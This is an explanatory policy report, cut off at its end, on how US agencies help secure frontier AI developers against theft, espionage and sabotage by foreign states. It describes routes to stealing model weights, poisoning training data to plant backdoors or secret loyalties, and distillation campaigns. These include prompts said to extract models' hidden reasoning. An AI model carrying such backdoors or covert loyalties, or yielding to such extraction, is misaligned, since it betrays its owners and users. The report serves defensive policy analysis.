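# Government roles in securing frontier AI developers against state threats

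## What do hostile states want from AI developers, and who in government can help?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability. Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are private-sector American firms. Foreign governments have reasons to copy these firms' technology and sometimes to sabotage it. The state threat to a developer consists of theft, espionage, recruitment, coercion and sabotage by a foreign government or people acting for it. Counterintelligence, the work of detecting, warning of and disrupting foreign intelligence operations, has traditionally belonged to governments. But AI developers guard their own offices and networks, so they and governments share the job of protecting them against states, with no settled division of labor.

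Hostile states have more to gain from targeting AI developers as models become more capable. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) focus on a developer close to automating AI research itself, and note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. At that stage, they argue, a model is more valuable for speeding up research inside the company than for serving customers. A rival state then gains both by obtaining the model and by stopping the other side from having it.

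### What a state could take or damage

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the obvious target because whoever copies them can run the model without its developer. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. Running such a model cost under half a cent for about 750 words of text. A thief with the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, and no one monitors how it is used.

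Research methods are smaller and harder to secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and design know-how that make models better. These are held in code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. Staff knowledge is therefore also a target, because a state that recruits the right engineer may not need to break in.

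Data centers are exposed to sabotage, which could stop a developer's work without any theft. A subtler attack would compromise the integrity of a model, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that an intruder could do this by poisoning training data. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes two possible results: backdoors (hidden behavior that a chosen trigger sets off) and secret loyalties (a model that covertly serves someone other than its owner). The developer would go on using and selling such a model, and the government might use it too.

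### The routes in

RAND listed 38 ways to obtain model weights, in nine categories, and found that real attackers had already used the vast majority of them. Many involve ordinary hacking through stolen passwords, unpatched software, or "zero-days" (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about). An intelligence service can also bribe or extort an employee, or get its own candidate hired.

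Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given to a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts this among several recent lapses at Anthropic. A state can also tamper with hardware before delivery, enter a building, or pick up the signals that equipment leaks. Another method is distillation, which means asking a model questions in bulk and training another model on the answers. This can copy the model's abilities without taking its weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

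These routes are independent, so even excellent software security does not protect against a bribed engineer. RAND also judged eight of the 38 routes to be feasible for states but out of reach for criminals, so a company that learns only from ordinary cybercrime will probably miss those eight.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to give companies and officials a common scale. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker a system should withstand and includes everything in the levels below it.

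| Level | What it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider threat program, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
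| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

At SL3 the defender assumes that an attacker may already be inside, perhaps as an employee, and so cuts down the number of people and programs that can touch the weights. SL4 is for operations that the top states can each run more than a hundred times a year. Against them RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. It wants confidential computing, in which a chip shields data even from the rest of the machine during use, and physical limits on how fast data can leave. The arithmetic behind such limits is simple. Two terabytes of weights would take more than six years to leave through a link capped at 10 kilobytes a second. (A research insight a few lines long would take no time at all,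 so the same trick does little for research methods.)

SL5 is meant to defend against the handful of operations that a leading state prioritizes most. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an operation as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft proposes a network with no outside connections, with the model weights held in even more isolated enclaves inside it, each in a single building. They would require large transfers between enclaves to use encrypted physical media, and they concede that this may rule out training one model across several distant sites.

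In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The 32 people it interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper half of the scale is best read as informed judgment, since nobody has tested it against the attackers it describes.

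### Where developers stand

The latest public assessment dates from December 4, 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that neither company had sufficient protection against sophisticated attacks by China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3.

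Other estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from earlier in 2026, also places frontier companies broadly at SL3. It notes that Anthropic had adopted some SL4-type measures, such as running only approved programs and capping outgoing data, though it enforced the cap through network controls rather than the hardware SL4 calls for. In the undated talk *Security*, the draft SL5 standard's lead author guessed that most developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3.

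At Anthropic, at least, the shortfall matched a published plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's policy at the time, whose "ASL-3" security standard was meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later to protect against theft by states.

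None of these estimates puts a developer fully at SL4, the first level meant to protect against state hackers. But the estimates rely on anonymous sources and educated guesses, which are weak evidence, and RAND did not design its benchmarks as a compliance test.

### Why a company may not get there alone

Intelligence agencies can watch attackers, while a developer sees only its own network. RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a company cannot learn about them from incident reports. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, adds that US agencies have long experience running secure facilities and can share that expertise even when sharing intelligence would expose a classified source. The engineering remains difficult even with both kinds of help. CSET expects that even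 the option of securing some weights against states could take years to develop, because large numbers of untrusted users constantly query the models.

A company also lacks a state's powers. It can check a job applicant's references, but it cannot search intelligence files or arrest anyone. Thiergart and colleagues describe their staff vetting scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances, and they leave open whether it would be good enough. A company also cannot threaten a foreign government with sanctions. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United States has never declared how it would respond to the theft of weights, and that no office is responsible for working this out. An attacker may therefore reasonably conclude that the attempt is worth the risk.

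If a foreign military uses a stolen model for cyberattacks, most of the harm falls on people who have nothing to do with the developer. Economists would call this a market failure, because the developer pays for protection while others get much of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. A developer that would lose $5 billion in a theft would turn the safeguard down, because it would save the developer only $500 million on average. But if the country would lose $50 billion, the safeguard would be worth $5 billion to the country.

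*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI and adds that competition makes the problem worse, since a company that slows down for security may lose ground to rivals that do not. It cites the chemical industry as a precedent. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and Congress required those sites to take security measures because an accident or attack would hurt the neighbors more than the owner.

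They also set out the case against intervention. Developers already have money, expertise and commercial reasons to protect their secrets, and several have published security commitments. Strict rules could shut out smaller firms or slow American companies while Chinese competitors carry on. The argument has some merit, since investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and a company worth that much has a lot to protect. But it is strongest for theft by a commercial rival. An intelligence service that copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and if it never sells the model, the developer may not lose any customers.

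Public money is one possible remedy. Gekker and colleagues want government to help fund security measures that no single company can justify commercially. Their proposal warrants some caution because three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and, as they disclose, could profit from the recommendations. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the top security level.

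### Help, conditions and compulsion

What a government can do for a developer's security, or to it, falls into three kinds.

- **Help:** the state offers something, such as a warning about an attacker or a test of the company's defenses, and the company may refuse it.
- **Conditions:** the state has something the company wants, such as a contract or access to classified information, and grants it only if the company meets security requirements.
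- **Compulsion:** a law or legal order binds the company whether or not it wants anything from the state, with penalties for disobedience.

Government help is useful to a company that lacks knowledge or powers. It does much less for one that lacks a reason to spend, and that is when conditions or compulsion may be justified. Mitch and colleagues broadly expect voluntary collaboration to bring the least security and the lightest burden, and enforced standards to bring the most security and the heaviest burden. They place conditions on federal business in between, because a company can avoid them by not selling to the government.

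Those ratings are judgments. The same researchers studied seven security regimes in other industries and could not tell which produced the best security, because too little data is public. Still, the regimes' histories suggest weaknesses in both voluntary and mandatory rules. The US electricity industry ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some utilities did not fully comply, and in 2005 Congress made the standards enforceable. Health data rules are mandatory, but the office that enforces them lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches rose sharply.

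### Who does what in Washington

No single US agency is in charge of protecting AI developers. The table draws mainly on Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide to the agencies' roles after two presidential directives of June 2026. For the defense counterintelligence agency, it draws mainly on Mitch and colleagues.

| Body | What it brings to a developer's security | Kind of action |
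|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Foreign signals intelligence and cyber expertise. Its AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, can run attack exercises with willing companies, assist with staff vetting and help harden data centers | Help |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Leads federal investigations of cyber intrusions and enforces computer crime law against intruders | Help |
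| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Security guidance and joint cyber defense work with AI companies. Its binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies | Help |
| Department of Commerce | Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements; its Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls | Help (CAISI), compulsion (export controls) |
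| Department of Energy | National laboratories with classified facilities, supercomputers and nuclear expertise | Help |
| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) | Oversees how contractors protect classified information | Conditions |
| Director of National Intelligence | Leads on setting priorities for collecting and analyzing intelligence about foreign AI | Help, mostly through other agencies |

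Most of the entries are forms of help, which agencies need staff to provide. According to Horizon, CISA had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year and was on its third acting director. It also described CAISI's future role as uncertain because some of its testing work seemed to be moving to the NSA. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy at the start of 2026 but had since become one of the most active departments in the field.

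## What has the White House ordered agencies to do?

A US president can direct federal agencies without waiting for Congress. Since 2024, two presidents have used that power to involve agencies in protecting AI developers. Their directives bind the agencies, but no directive requires developers to accept help or improve their security.

### Two earlier attempts

In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. He made foreign operations against the American AI sector a top priority for intelligence collection and ordered agencies to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, classifies the memorandum as applying mainly to government rather than private companies.

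President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covered some of the same topics, but as recommendations without deadlines. It called for defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies, along with CAISI, to work with leading developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. It also proposed a center for sharing information about AI threats.

Trump then signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, and a memorandum on June 5. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) traces much of the government's concern at the time to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can rapidly find weaknesses in computer networks. The order deals mostly with the harm such models could do to people other than their developers, while the memorandum contains the help for developers.

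### What section 4(c) offers developers

Most of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, concerns how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. Section 4(c), however, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" that would help secure the most advanced American AI. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center.

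The word "shall" requires the agencies to develop partnerships, but only with "willing" companies, so the agencies could comply in full while the most exposed developer stayed out. The partnerships "may include" six kinds of help, so an agency could offer only one.

Agencies can share threat intelligence with a company, meaning what they know about attackers and their methods. The section creates no new way to give classified material to staff who lack clearances.

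**Joint AI red-team exercises.** In a red-team exercise, specialists play the attacker. The term is ambiguous here because AI companies also use it for attempts to make a model misbehave. If NSA staff attacked a developer's network using a foreign intelligence service's methods, the exercise could be the first real test of RAND's upper security levels.

Agencies could help with personnel vetting by checking a company's staff against government files. Section 4(c) does not specify which employees and records a check would cover, or how much the company would learn from the result.

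The memorandum limits joint security research to work that "the private sector cannot undertake alone". The hardware needed for SL4 and SL5 would be an obvious candidate.

**Data center protection.** The text refers to the physical and cyber security of "our Nation's data centers", a much wider category than the sites that train frontier models. Developers often rent computing from cloud companies, so the owner of a site may need to be willing as well. (A separate provision asks for a plan for secure government computing sites.)

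Section 4(c) would give AI developers technical support similar to that given to the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military and work under its security rules. It would not extend those rules to AI developers. The NSA already has staff for this kind of work. Horizon notes that the agency's AI Security Center is part of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defense contractors.

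The list of responsible agencies has odd gaps. The memorandum is addressed to the FBI's director, among others, yet section 4(c) does not name the bureau. The memorandum does not mention the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI. The agencies must coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable".

### What came of the October deadline

The 120-day deadline passed on October 3, 2026. Section 4(c) does not require the agencies to publish anything about the partnerships or report on them to the White House, so it would be hard for outsiders to tell if the agencies missed the deadline. Two other tasks with the same deadline, a joint strategy for AI risk management and a set of standard testing methods, did have to go to White House officials for review.

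Some of the agencies' public work matches the section's aims. The distillation advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI gave developers information about the only kind of attack named in section 4(c). But agencies can publish an advisory without partnering with anyone, so it does not show that any developer has taken part in a joint exercise or received help with vetting.

Memorandum 11 also rescinded the 2024 memorandum. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in policy for national security agencies.

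Biden had given priority to intelligence about foreign operations against American AI companies. Section 4(e) of the new memorandum instead has the Director of National Intelligence prioritize intelligence about foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. The difference may matter to developers, because an analyst could follow the new instruction and learn a lot about a Chinese model but little about foreign attempts to recruit engineers in San Francisco. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may cover this gap.

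### Early access under the executive order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lists protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries among its aims, but none of its specific tasks is devoted to that. The order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but this covers a spy who steals a model only if the spy uses AI to steal it.

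For developers, the most important part is a system for early government access. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark (a set of tests) for models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should evaluate the models.

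The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the industry. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and they can jointly choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to other trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. The government would therefore see the model when hardly anyone else outside the company has. News reports often describe this instead as a 30-day review before public release.

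An agency that gets access must meet "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order does not define "appropriate" or set a penalty for breaking these requirements, and like most executive orders it creates no right that a company could enforce in court. If a model leaked from an agency, its developer would need another legal basis for a claim, such as a signed nondisclosure agreement.

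### Does access make the government another target?

Giving government testers access to unreleased models probably adds security risk, though how much depends on the form of access, which the order leaves open. If testers only send questions to a model on the developer's servers, an intruder who took over a tester's account could use the model and perhaps distill it, but the weights would stay on those servers. If the developer instead handed over the weights, there would be a second copy to steal, and its security would depend on the agency holding it. A classified NSA network might protect that copy better than a company near SL3 protects the original, but some other participating offices might not.

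Security concerns extend beyond model weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. It also says participating companies can expect more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-team results. Some of the answers would reveal research methods.

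Outsiders besides the government also have access. GovExec reports that in the week of the order, Anthropic was extending early use of Mythos to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. By comparison, a few government testers who can only query the model add fairly little risk. Transferring the weights would be a much bigger step and would deserve its own security agreement.

### A framework that few people can read

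The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, meaning the public can't download it, and that has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the government reviews submitted models under "agreed-upon security terms". Those terms presumably include the safeguards that the order promised,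 and outsiders would need to see the terms to judge whether access is safe. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The group complains that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release, with no oversight from Congress (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

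The two sides reached an agreement that month, and yet the administration still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Its letter of October 30 came with an index of what it was holding back, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes:

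- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31.
- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages, is the record the government cites for its legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They run from June 25 to September 17.

Based on the dates, the government was clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished, so the system was already in use. The index has no information on how agencies protect the models they receive.

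The government's reasons for secrecy, which include national security and the confidentiality of the companies' customer lists, have some weight. A list of organizations with early access would show a foreign intelligence service whom to hack, and a published threshold might help a developer build a model that falls just under it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), though critical of the secrecy, concedes that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. It is harder to see why the agencies' general security duties, as opposed to their technical details, would have to stay secret.

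### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to adopt "Super Intelligence," his new term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the whole system. The risks covered are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Mascellino mentions no commitment on theft, espionage or sabotage by foreign states.

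An auditor could still check a company's security against spies if the company asked. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could discuss the subject at those meetings. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

### What a directive cannot do without money or law

Both June directives are subject to existing law and to the money Congress has already provided. A president can tell the NSA to give developers higher priority, but every analyst who moves to that work has to leave other work. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for the order's new tasks. Treasury, for example, had not specifically requested money in its 2027 budget for the clearinghouse the order told it to set up for finding and fixing software flaws. The Office of the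 National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the order's drafting, has only a few dozen staff, and some of those working on AI had recently left, according to Horizon.

A directive also cannot impose duties on companies without legal authority. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing or new statute. Requiring developers to reach SL4 by a certain date would likewise need a legal basis, and neither directive cites one.

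But a president can use other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps left the framework "voluntary" in name only, though it concedes that the action against Anthropic's Mythos may have been legitimate.

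This dispute matters for the partnerships in section 4(c). A red-team exercise helps most when a company lets the attackers find its worst weaknesses, but a developer may hesitate to show those to a government that can restrict its products. Memorandum 11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. On the other hand, a developer that wants to stay on good terms with the government may accept help it would otherwise turn down.

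Directives are also easy to undo. Trump rescinded Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, and the 2024 memorandum lasted less than 20 months. That is a short time for slower kinds of help, such as joint research on SL5 hardware. Nguyen, a former NSA official, wants Congress to put the main elements of Memorandum 11 into law and to fund talent, computing and independent evaluation. He does not name the partnerships with developers among those elements.

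The clearinghouse, known as GOLD EAGLE, depends on Congress for statutory protections as well as money. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) points out that, by the government's own account, the clearinghouse requires these protections. They were due to lapse on September 30, 2026 unless Congress extended them.

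## What threat intelligence do agencies share with AI companies?

Congress extended the clearinghouse's legal protections under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 only until December 11, 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The act shields companies that report attacks to the government or to each other. Agencies can also tell companies what they learn by watching foreign hackers. The value of this intelligence to an AI developer depends on how much of a secret report reaches its security team, and how soon.

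### From an intercept to a company's defenders

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which a foreign intelligence service discusses a password it stole from a developer's supplier. The NSA classifies its report on them because the foreign service would change how it communicates if it knew the agency was listening. The developer's staff can't read the report without clearances, so an analyst writes a second version that omits "sources and methods", meaning anything that shows how the agency got the information. The agency must then approve that version for release.

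Approval takes time, and the foreign service may use the password in the meantime. The rewriting also removes detail, often the detail the company needs. "Check your suppliers' accounts" is safe to release, but it applies to any company at any time. Naming the supplier would be much more useful, but could reveal the intercept if only three people in the foreign service knew about that supplier.

An agency might warn one company privately or publish an advisory for everyone. It can also release technical indicators, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses or the digital fingerprints of the attacker's files, which a company can load into its monitoring software. Indicators usually reveal less about the agency's source than a written account does. But they become outdated quickly, because an attacker can switch to a new address, and a developer cannot tell from an address alone whether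 the intruder wants model weights or payroll records.

The last step is for companies to report back to the agencies. In *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an August advisory, the FBI and NSA ask anyone who sees related activity to contact the FBI with the time and place, the type of activity, the equipment affected and a contact person. CISA (2025) published a playbook on how companies can voluntarily report incidents involving AI systems and what the agency does with the reports. Agencies can use these reports to learn which warnings matched real attacks. But a company may not report an incident if it fears lawsuits or worrying its customers.

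The August advisory is labeled TLP:CLEAR, so recipients may share it without restriction. The hackers can therefore read it too and see which of their methods the agencies have noticed.

### The NSA's centers for working with companies

The NSA works with companies through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity firms by September 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). In 2023 the NSA added the AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center.

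Kristina Walter, who then ran the Collaboration Center, told the newspaper that she wanted a much smaller group of AI partners, chosen for their effect on national security, but she did not name them. The NSA would tell them what it knew about states that target or misuse AI, and they could do what they wanted with the information. She also planned to publish advisories jointly with them.

In *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the NSA says the unit's mission is to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. A developer with no military business does not clearly fit that mission. But the agency also says it wants to work with industry to defend the nation's AI, and its definition of AI security includes protecting models and training data from theft.

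Little is public about results. The Washington Times reports one case, described by an NSA official, in which the agency knew that hackers were after a capability offered by one of the center's partners. The agency bought one of the devices for its own experts to examine and worked with four companies to reduce the danger. This help went further than a list of addresses could. But the official did not name the companies or describe the outcome, and the case did not concern an AI developer. The figure of 1,000 firms measures the center's membership, not how many attacks it has stopped.

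### The agency also wants the models

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* explains that access could mean using a model through the developer's service, running a copy inside a government system, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which companies were involved or whether any had handed over an unreleased model.

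The NSA offers to protect developers, but it is also a customer and decides which models the June executive order covers. These roles can support each other, since an agency that relies on a model has a good reason to keep rivals from stealing it. They can also make a developer more reluctant to show NSA staff the weaknesses in its network, since the people who buy or evaluate its models might hear about them.

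In 2024 Walter said that the Collaboration Center's work with companies had no role in offensive cyber operations. She also said that partnering with the center does not attract extra attacks, because hostile states target such companies anyway. This second claim is plausible for a company that only exchanges warnings with the NSA, but less convincing if the NSA uses the company's model against foreign networks, because the targeted states would have an added reason to steal or sabotage the model. Defense One cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA was testing how well Anthropic's Mythos finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

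### Distillation before the advisory

Distillation is the best public example of this kind of sharing, although the companies knew a lot before the government published anything. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed distillation campaigns against their models. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure the most detailed. Anthropic described three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

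On April 23 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy answered with a memo to federal agencies, NSTM-4. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists the memo's four commitments: to tell American AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, help them coordinate with each other, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

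The memo blamed entities "principally based in China" but did not name them. A day later, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about the three firms Anthropic had named.

### What the September advisory said

The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on September 8, 138 days after the memo. They allege that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) over millions of exchanges, starting by late 2024. The table is based on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

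| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | What it allegedly used them for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, and Grok 4 | Training its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Coding, math and other skills in Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agent tasks in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Its M2 model |
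| StepFun | Claude and several versions of GPT-5 | Coding and agent tasks in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The companies allegedly opened accounts in bulk, pooled premium subscriptions and spread their requests across them. Some requests went through "transfer stations", gray-market services that resell access to American models at a fraction of the official price and hide the customer's location. Others went through cloud providers or aggregators (services that offer many companies' models in one place), which removed identifying data. If a provider blocked one route, the system automatically switched to another. DeepSeek also allegedly used prompts that got models to write out reasoning their providers meant to keep hidden. This reasoning is valuable for training another model because it shows how to work through a problem as well as the answer.

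The agencies also said DeepSeek's claim that V3 cost $5.6 million to train is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. SecureWorld notes that they based this criticism on DeepSeek's own technical report and offered no independent estimate.

The agencies asked American AI companies to do three things at once, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. The first was to improve detection. Suspicious signs include a new account that jumps straight to maximum use and many accounts that behave alike at the same times. Another was for model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see.

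The third measure, which was more controversial, called for providers to subtly change their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, for instance by giving shallower reasoning. A distiller who knew about the change would move to another account. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that each mistake leaves an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to find out. This is a good objection, because a business that runs a large benchmark can look a lot like a distiller. The agencies' list also includes milder changes, such as a different style or another correct line of reasoning, which would harm an innocent customer much less.

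### What it added

Anthropic knew without the NSA's help that someone was distilling Claude. It had already publicly accused four of the six companies, adding Alibaba in the spring. The other two, StepFun and Z.AI, were less familiar names.

The advisory's more useful addition was to describe the campaigns against four American developers together and link them to particular Chinese models. Anthropic, for example, can't see what its own customers ask GPT or Gemini. The advisory also described four techniques missing from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. A small provider or a cloud company that had never investigated distillation could probably learn a lot from it. The largest developers would have found some of their own evidence in it, because the agencies drew partly on what industry had disclosed.

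The advisory says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the advisory offers no direct evidence that Beijing directed them, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. Intelligence agencies are much better placed than companies to find out whether a foreign government is behind an attack, but the public version of the advisory has little on this point. The agencies may have removed the evidence to protect a source, or they may have had none.

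The advisory was also slow, coming out in September, almost two years after the first campaigns it covers. By comparison, the agencies described MiniMax switching to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours. They may have briefed developers privately much earlier, but for everyone else the advisory served mainly as a record of the campaigns.

### The 2015 Act and antitrust law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets companies exchange threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Companies that follow its rules, which include removing unrelated personal information, cannot be held liable for the sharing itself. The Act also exempts these exchanges between competitors from antitrust law.

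In early December 2026 the Act was in force under a stopgap that had only days left. It had already lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups were pressing for a ten-year extension as part of the annual defense bill. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

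Even a permanent Act might not clearly cover distillation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that solely violates consumer terms of service. Someone who pays for an ordinary account and sends far too many queries could arguably fall under that exclusion. Fake identities and jailbreaks make it easier to argue that the Act applies, but a cautious company lawyer would still hesitate to rely on it.

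A Just Security article argues that narrow exchanges of information about distillation would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but that having to analyze each case slows sharing. It recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance like their 2014 statement that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing about cyberattacks, and that Congress then write a specific protection for AI security into law. Guidance would be quicker than legislation, but a later administration could withdraw it.

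### Where AI companies can compare notes

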